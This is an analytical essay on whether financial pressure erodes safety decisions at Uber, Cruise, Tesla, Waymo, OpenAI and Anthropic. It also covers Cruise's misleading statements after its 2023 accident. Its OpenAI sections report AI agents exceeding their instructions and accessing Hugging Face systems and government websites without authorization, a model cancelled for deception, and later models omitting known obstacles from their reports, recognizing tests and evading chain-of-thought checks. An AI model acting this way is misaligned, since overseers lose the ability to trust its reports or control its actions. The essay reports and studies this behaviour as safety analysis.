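Uber's decision to use one operator is harder to attribute to the planned ride, because that decision came before the November document. But insiders also alleged that Uber paid some employees bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since ended them. In a safety report after the crash, it acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". For example, counting the miles a car drove without human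 help could discourage operators from taking over.

The evidence suggests that Uber's staff knew how weak the software was but badly overestimated the operator who was supposed to make up for it. All the employees Business Insider interviewed said that engineers knew the software was immature and that it had trouble predicting what pedestrians would do. The email also shows that its writers didn't trust the software to handle an emergency. They relied on the operator instead, as Boeing had relied on pilots.

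The leaders may have understood both weaknesses. According to insiders, a lead operator emailed the head of the unit a few days before the crash to complain about working conditions, including the switch to one operator. The launch-or-wait rule shows how strong the leaders' temptation could have been. Suppose they thought careful testing carried a 1% risk of a fatal accident and, if no accident occurred, gave the unit an 80% chance of surviving. If they cared only about keeping the unit alive, and a shortcut would secure its future unless there was an accident, they would take the shortcut as long as its risk was below about 21%. But no published document contains a leader's estimate of the risk, so whether they took such a gamble remains unproven.

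### Twenty feet in San Francisco

At Cruise, the main dispute is about disclosure. On the evening of October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and then fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported that engineers it hired had concluded that the car hit the woman because the Nissan had thrown her into its path. The car then dragged her because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact but keep it stopped after a frontal one.

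The law firm Quinn Emanuel later examined what Cruise had told people about the accident, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. Staff initially had only a short video that ended before the dragging. They were angry that news reports blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege".

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting that more than 100 employees joined. Cruise's senior leaders discussed it soon afterwards and decided not to correct their statement to the press. Staff kept telling journalists well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

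Cruise also briefed several public bodies that day, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety nationally, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

| Audience | What Cruise showed on October 3 | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
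| NHTSA | The full video, which cut out; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | Nothing at the meeting |
| DMV | The full video, according to most Cruise staff who were there; a video that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video | Discussed it in detail, according to Cruise staff |
| Journalists | A clip that ended around the moment of impact | That the car had stopped immediately |

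Cruise had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the DMV that day, because the department's director was already due to visit Cruise's offices to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging.

### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. It said staff expected regulators to understand the video without explanation and planned to answer questions about it.

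The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any of the regulators, but its report includes material that embarrassed both clients. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing suggest that a senior lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff prepared an answer in case the agency asked about the movement, but they did not mention it when the video failed and nobody asked.

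Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., less than three hours after the briefing ended, which suggests it hadn't planned to hide the dragging from the agency. But about an hour later, it submitted a written accident report that omitted the dragging, although the rules required it to describe what happened after a crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report. The lawyer who had reportedly called the dragging the biggest issue was one of two people who had to approve the draft.

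In a second report a week later, Cruise said there was nothing to add. The paralegal had asked colleagues for updates, and one had replied that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of the woman's medical condition. Cruise first included the dragging in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

The federal government took a harsher view of the written reports than Quinn Emanuel had. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with NHTSA and said it had found four earlier reports that needed correcting. Later that year, it admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It paid a $500,000 fine, less than it had been losing every two hours before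 the accident. In return, prosecutors deferred the case under a three-year agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent dealt mainly with the October 3 meetings, while the criminal charge concerned a written report. Cruise's admission is strong evidence against the company, but a company facing trial may admit to more than a jury would have found. The deception of journalists is the clearest part of the case. Senior staff knew the statement was false, discussed correcting it and chose not to. One employee wrote that the leaders were leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

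Like Sarepta, Cruise was more open with a regulator than with the public, which fits the gamble view poorly. It did not mention the dragging to the DMV on October 3, but it gave the full video to NHTSA, which could order a recall.

### Whether to keep the cars on the road

Cruise's leaders also had to judge whether the fault was likely to hurt someone else. On the afternoon after the accident, safety and engineering staff asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify a suspension. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case".

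Vogt could argue that this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, and that another driver had thrown the woman in front of it. But one injury is weak evidence of how rare such injuries are. By the usual statistical standard, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. He also had to consider every other situation in which a person might end up under a car that mistook the collision for a side impact.

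Cruise put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop, as the belief view would lead us to expect from a company that needed to expand. Nothing in Quinn Emanuel's report suggests that Vogt privately thought the risk was high. But a financially secure company might have made the same decision, because a fleet that had driven five million miles with one such injury would have seemed safe to many managers. About a month after the accident, and after the DMV had suspended its permits, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

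### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It started with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On September 3, 2026, it added a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Uber's software had relied on a person who could brake, but nobody inside a Cybercab can brake with a pedal, so safety depends more on Tesla's judgment of its software.

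The day the Cybercabs entered service, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified that they met federal safety standards. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the agency wants to know how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards didn't apply to the Cybercab. This is partly a legal question, because some standards assume that a car has a driver. An open inquiry isn't evidence that the cars are unsafe.

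In October 2026, NHTSA also began evaluating a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit near schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, three of them from social media. It lists no crashes or injuries from the alleged speeding, and it doesn't cover crashes from other causes. The agency had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

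If Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis, as estimated, it needs roughly a thousand times as many to meet the target in Musk's pay award. That gives Musk a reason to expand quickly, but it doesn't show that he has accepted more danger to do so. Tesla used human observers in the first year and started with a small number of Cybercabs, which suggests some caution.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking Tesla's judgment. Through 2025, NHTSA's public data omitted descriptions of Tesla's robotaxi crashes because Tesla claimed they were confidential business information. Even complete data would leave a lot open to dispute. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before statisticians could be reasonably confident that it was involved in fewer deaths per mile. Until then, a developer has to rely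 on less serious crashes and simulations, which are easier to interpret too optimistically.

### What a rich parent changes

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Alphabet could close Waymo as GM closed Cruise, but it has paid for self-driving research since 2009, and Waymo didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020.

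Waymo's published safety record is good. In 2025, its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo chose the comparison, but it published much of the underlying crash data, so others could check the result.

This fits both the belief view and the gamble view, which predict that a developer with enough money to wait will be safer. But Waymo also started earlier than its rivals and has more experience, which could explain its record equally well. Cruise had a rich parent too. GM made about $10 billion in 2023, the year of Cruise's accident. A rich parent helps only if the unit's managers believe the parent will keep funding them while they solve a safety problem.

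Alphabet's money has not prevented ordinary failures at Waymo either. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and dangerous to children. Waymo was under little threat of closure but made a mistake much like the one in the petition against Tesla, as we would expect on the routine view.

### How the programs at Uber and Cruise ended

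Uber stopped testing immediately after Herzberg's death, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. But Uber's self-driving unit was still under pressure to show progress. Documents seen by Business Insider show that its senior leaders heard in September 2018 that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". In December 2020, Uber gave the unit to another developer, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

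Cruise stopped driving nationwide in October 2023. Vogt and several other senior managers left before the end of the year. GM funded the robotaxi business for another year and then stopped, citing the time and money needed to expand it and the growing competition.

A serious accident can be disastrous for a unit like these, as the caution view holds. Uber lost nine months of road testing after its accident, and Cruise lost its permits and its leaders after its own. Both units also became much more careful afterwards. But the caution view also predicts that managers will foresee the danger and take care beforehand. Uber instead removed the second operator, and Cruise left its cars on the road while it looked for a fix. Fear of ruin can restrain managers only if they think ruin is a real possibility, and both companies' records of driving without a serious accident made it seem remote.

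The accidents may not have decided the fate of either unit. Argo AI, a self-driving developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 without having had a comparable accident, because its backers no longer wanted to pay for a product that was still years away. Managers at Uber and Cruise therefore had good reason to fear that going slowly could also get their unit closed. They could hope to avoid an accident, but they needed more money every year.

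## OpenAI: shorter testing, a growing need for money and a cancelled release

Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise each relied on a parent company for money. OpenAI has no parent, so it has to persuade investors to cover its losses, and they judge it largely by its latest models. In September 2026, it set out to raise $30 billion, but on September 28 it canceled the release of its newest model because of safety problems. This is the hardest case to explain if money decides whether a developer goes ahead despite such problems.

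### How much money OpenAI needs

OpenAI soon needed more money after the $110 billion round that included Amazon's conditional investment. In September 2026, it began seeking another $30 billion, at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Investors showed little interest, so it lowered the target to $20 billion, and it was still struggling to raise that in early December, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. Investors complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was spending too quickly. Some may also have preferred its main rival, Anthropic, which raised $81 billion by going public in November. AI shares were also falling generally, which contributed to OpenAI's difficulties.

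Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 at $13.5 billion, without calling it adjusted. The Next Web, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Both figures may be right, because companies usually adjust a loss by leaving out certain costs, such as shares given to employees. By either figure, OpenAI spent more than $2 for every $1 it earned.

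In September, OpenAI also had to correct the annualized revenue figure it had given investors in August, from almost $70 billion to $50 billion. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Axios reported in October that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, so the drop was due to accounting and not a collapse in sales. Fortune reported that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI said revenue was growing rapidly.

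A stock-market listing could bring in much more money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company would be ready for one in 2027, according to Reuters. Until then, it depends on private investors.

### Whether its survival is at stake

At a loss of $13.5 billion a quarter, $20 billion would last OpenAI about four and a half months. The $10 billion it cut from its target would have lasted a little over two months, and the $110 billion from the earlier round would last about two years. These figures are rough because an operating loss includes some non-cash costs and excludes spending on equipment.

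OpenAI's survival was probably not at stake in late 2026. It would have been if the company had been likely to run out of cash within about a year, even after cutting whatever spending it could. But OpenAI was taking in about $4 billion a month, and investors were still offering money, though less than it wanted. It could also have spent less on developing new models, though the savings would have depended on its long-term contracts for computing power.

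Canceling one model therefore put OpenAI under commercial pressure (grade 1) but did not threaten its existence. No known payment depended on that model, since Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July.

Boeing was also at grade 1 when it launched the MAX, but it was profitable. OpenAI needs new money every year, and investors provide it because they expect better models. Its milestone is a series of releases, and it can withstand missing one. A delay of a few weeks does it little harm, but a year without a competitive model could drive away customers and investors and move OpenAI toward grade 3.

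### Shorter testing in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI had rushed model releases when it needed much less money. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into one week. Employees said OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

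In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months previously. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

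Whether that answer is adequate depends on how much faster the tests had become. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a fault, and are equally likely to find it on any day. They would have about an 11% chance of finding it in a week and a 95% chance in six months. If automation made them eight times as fast, the one-week chance would rise to about 61%. That is a big improvement, but they would still miss many faults that a longer test would catch.

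The next dispute came in December 2025, when OpenAI was hurrying to respond to a strong new model from Google. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees asked for more time before the release of GPT-5.2, and executives overruled them. The employees reportedly wanted the time to improve the model rather than to run more safety tests, so the dispute is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety judgment.

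OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 11, 2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as before. It also reported that GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of the model, was worse than its immediate predecessor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Some of the apparent decline came from grading errors, but the rest seemed to be real and involved requests for help with illicit activities. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the problem for future updates.

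### The releases of 2026

In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would approve access "customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Officials were worried about what people could do with such a capable model.

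OpenAI said it would continue testing during this preview while it worked toward a wider release. After a short delay, GPT-5.6 went live on July 9, according to Callahan in the trade publication Forkast.

That summer, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond their instructions and acted against systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next large model, because of cybersecurity concerns, but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had publicly slowed a model for that reason before.

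*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI then ran further tests and concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards under the company's safety framework. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity, and at first limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after news of the pause. Brockman told reporters that people might eventually see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

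| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late June | Began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| July 9 | Released GPT-5.6 widely |
| August | Paused parts of its work on Astra |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of September 21 | Released GPT-6 Sol and Luna; paused training of its most advanced models |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 7 | Updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
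| October 26 | Published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

OpenAI paused the training after disclosing further cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. It set no end date and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report.

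A pause in training affects future models but does not immediately reduce sales. OpenAI released Sol and Luna in about the same week as the pause, so it was still bringing out products while it held back the work that investors would pay for later. For a company short of cash, pausing training is cheaper than delaying a release. But OpenAI was also asking investors to bet on its future models at the time, so the pause still had a financial cost.

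### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). According to Beaumont, Jain also said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks. Customers want agents to be persistent, but a persistent agent may also try to get around a restriction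 instead of asking for permission.

The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and worse at staying within its authority. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards used in public products, and that GPT-6 Astra had done so in none.

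The Associated Press described the release as delayed, while other outlets called it cancelled. OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra by the time it released the model's successor, so the release was cancelled in practice. OpenAI published a safety report, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model with the same version number.

### Why OpenAI held it back

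The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's staff judged the danger correctly and its leaders listened. The company acted on concerns its researchers had raised, whereas Theranos launched its tests after its laboratory director had asked for a delay. The evidence was also hard to dismiss because OpenAI had a recent model that did better. Such a decision is consistent with the belief view when the evidence is clear enough.

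But sound judgment doesn't explain why OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 with a known weakness nine months earlier. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were probably more serious, since an agent that oversteps its authority can do damage itself, while a chatbot's answer to a forbidden question does harm only if a person acts on it. Still, OpenAI was more cautious in September 2026, when it was trying to raise $30 billion, than in December 2025, which suggests that a greater need for money doesn't always make companies less careful.

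OpenAI may also have feared another incident. If a new agent had broken into someone's systems in October, the company's own tests would have been evidence that OpenAI knew the model tended to overstep. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have increased revenue by 5%, or about $200 million a month, which is roughly $330 million over seven weeks. If another incident would have cost OpenAI $10 billion in lost business and investment, canceling the release made financial sense if it reduced the chance of an incident by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

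This resembles the caution view, because OpenAI would have been protecting its reputation with its funders. OpenAI could have launched, and it said it waited because of the danger. But a delay of a few weeks was unlikely to ruin the company, so its decision to wait is only weak evidence for that view.

Government attention may also have made OpenAI's leaders more careful, although no report says that officials asked them to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. The government had already restricted one release that year, OpenAI's agents had since accessed government websites, and President Trump was due to meet AI executives the day after the cancellation. Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, so releasing a model with these faults that autumn would have been embarrassing. The timing does not show that OpenAI staged the announcement for the meeting with Trump, since the news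 came from a newspaper.

Finally, OpenAI gave up little by canceling the release. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and already a strong product. Outside testers received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, four weeks after the cancellation, so work on a successor was probably well under way when OpenAI made the decision. Customers got that successor about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out, depending on which October date OpenAI had planned.

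Under the launch-or-wait rule, the decision depends heavily on the company's chance of surviving a delay. Suppose waiting would cut the risk of a ruinous accident to 1%. If OpenAI had a 99% chance of surviving the wait, even owners who cared nothing about strangers would wait when the risk of launching immediately was above about 2%. With only a 50% chance of survival, they would wait only if that risk was above about 50%. OpenAI could afford to wait, so the cancellation doesn't contradict the gamble view.

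A low cost can explain why the need for money didn't prevent the cancellation, but OpenAI still needed a reason to cancel. Most likely, test results and the recent incidents gave it one, and the approaching successor made it easy to act on. The case is good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure can put safety ahead of a release date, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had three months of cash left and no other model on the way.

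OpenAI confirmed this cancellation only after a newspaper had reported it, so there may also be cases that never became public. Outsiders will underestimate the company's caution if it has quietly dropped other models, and overestimate it if employees raised similar concerns about models that it went on to release.

### The same two faults in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects and Sol as a more efficient model for everyday work.

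The new model seems to have matched GPT-6 Astra on staying within its authority, but it was less honest about obstacles it met. Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), especially those involving long tasks, according to the summary of OpenAI's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file it needed might not mention this in its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

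OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for dishonesty, and seven weeks later released another model that was less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra. It may have had good reasons, because failing to mention an obstacle is usually less harmful than deceiving a user, and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. It may also have lowered its standard as investors lost interest and Anthropic prepared to go public. Outsiders can't compare the two models' results, because OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, and it never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

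OpenAI listed the problem among the main points of its safety overview, which doesn't fit the gamble view well. It also reported that the new models had at first become easier to jailbreak, and that it had changed which high-risk requests they refused. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly.

Two other findings make the results harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, so it may behave better in tests than in real use. In some tests it was also better at evading checks of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes that a new model with the same scores as an old one is probably less safe. He also thought GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its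 most aligned model, was already badly aligned.

If people can read the same scores in such different ways, motivated reasoning can more easily affect their judgment. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was clear because the model visibly misbehaved. A later model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would get good scores, and OpenAI's staff would have no obvious reason to doubt them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

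SecureBio, an outside group that examines whether AI models could help people misuse biology, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It had 18 days, which is more time than some testers reportedly had in 2025 but far less than the six months of testing for GPT-4.

Within four days, SecureBio found a serious fault when it tested whether the model would help someone get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models tested before release had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. The versions with all the normal safeguards had refused throughout. This supports OpenAI's claim that short tests can work,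 at least when testers already know what to look for, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar faults they would have found with more time.

### Records that would settle the question

Barez welcomed the cancellation but said that outsiders need a way to find out how the company makes such decisions. Several kinds of internal record would help.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, with pass marks written beforehand | Whether OpenAI lowered its standard between September and November |
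| Employees' private estimates of the chance of another incident | Whether staff thought GPT-6.2 Astra was safe, or more dangerous than OpenAI admitted |
| September forecasts of when GPT-6.2 Astra would be ready | Whether leaders knew that canceling its predecessor would cost little |
| Cash forecasts and messages to investors | Whether anyone thought the delay could threaten the company |
| Notes of conversations with officials before September 28 | Whether the government influenced the decision |
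| Safety objections to every release in 2026, and the replies | Whether the cancellation was typical or an exception |

The gamble view would gain support if staff privately thought GPT-6.2 Astra was much more dangerous than OpenAI admitted. The belief view would gain support if staff privately thought the danger was low but had examined bad results more skeptically than good ones, especially if they had become more optimistic as the funding round faltered. The routine view would gain support if the warnings about GPT-6.2 Astra never reached the people who approved its release.

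The September forecasts would be the best test of the view that OpenAI cancelled the release out of caution. If OpenAI's leaders expected a better model within weeks, they gave up little by cancelling this one. They took a real financial risk for safety if they thought a successor was many months away and investors might leave in the meantime.

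## Safety promises and disclosure at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's internal records are private, but frontier labs publish their safety frameworks and most of their system cards. If financial dependence on a capability milestone weakens safety judgment, labs can be expected to loosen their promises or disclose less as more of their money depends on the next model.

The four labs' finances differ, which allows a rough comparison. Google's parent, Alphabet, can fund AI models with money from its other businesses. Anthropic has a lot of cash but has signed contracts for far more computing power than its current revenue would cover. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have made heavy losses.

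### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards a model would need at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The next three versions of the policy retained this commitment. From October 2024, however, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

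Anthropic's promise put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. The company risked little by making it, because its 2023 revenue was only $41 million, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), and its models were not yet capable enough for the strictest rules to apply.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security rules so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that rule, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out at the time. The change may have been sensible, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but Anthropic made it just as the original rule was about to become a burden.

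The larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own commitments, which include a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, some of them reviewed by outside experts. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

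Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic makes the same argument at greater length in its policy, saying that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research (quoted in PC Gamer).

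Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and denied giving in to market pressure. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He still credited Anthropic for saying so openly, which he thought much better than quietly breaking the promise later.

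Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, so a shortage of cash can't explain the timing. It then issued four more versions of the policy by July 8. That made five versions in four and a half months, compared with four in the first 29 months. Frequent revision doesn't necessarily weaken the rules, but a rule restrains a company less if the company can rewrite it within weeks.

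### An argument that every lab can use

Kaplan could be right. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. Its models add two percentage points to the risk, and its research and example take three points off the risk from other labs. If Anthropic stopped, the risk would rise to 11%. But if its research and example take off only one point, stopping would lower the risk to 9%.

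Nobody can measure either number, and the people estimating them own shares in Anthropic, which favors motivated reasoning. Anthropic's staff could sincerely overestimate how much their presence improves other labs' behavior, as the advisers in the company-valuation experiment sincerely misjudged the company's value.

Every lab can also justify continuing development on the grounds that it is the most careful. If four labs all believe this, none of them stops, even though at least three are wrong.

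Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. Its defenders can say that it had hoped other labs and governments would follow its example, and learned that they wouldn't do so quickly enough, which is a real change in the evidence. But pausing had also become far more expensive by 2026, and a promise to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing is expensive.

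Anthropic did keep another restriction that month, refusing to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

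Anthropic kept, on principle, a restriction that threatened some of its sales, but gave up one that could have stopped it from building better models. One would expect this if dependence on capability, rather than on money in general, weakens promises. But it is only one comparison, and Kaplan's argument would also explain it, because refusing a customer doesn't take a lab out of the race.

### Plenty of cash and $895 billion in commitments

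Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, and it made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about $72 billion of this was a non-cash loss, recorded because securities that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable.

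Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Anthropic's larger financial risk comes from its commitments to pay for computing, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion based on an amended filing from early November. Estimates from the first filing ranged from over $530 billion to about $800 billion, probably because they included different contracts.

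At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If it paid them evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year. Without growth, Anthropic would be short by $22 billion a year before paying staff or any other costs. Its cash would cover that gap for about six years.

Anthropic therefore belongs at grade 1 (commercial pressure). It could survive a delayed model or even a bad year, but it can't meet its commitments without a lot of growth, which probably requires better models. Customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can end its contracts. Huxiu reports that usage-based billing made up 83% of its revenue in 2025. Anthropic also warns that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements and cause it to lose access to computing power (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary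 risks*).

The contracts also make a pause more expensive. If half of the $90 billion a year went to training new models, a six-month pause in training would leave Anthropic paying over $22 billion for computers it wasn't using, unless it could rent them out or use them to serve customers. Signing such contracts makes a company more dependent on capability gains, even if it has years of cash.

### What Anthropic told investors

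Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on October 26, 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

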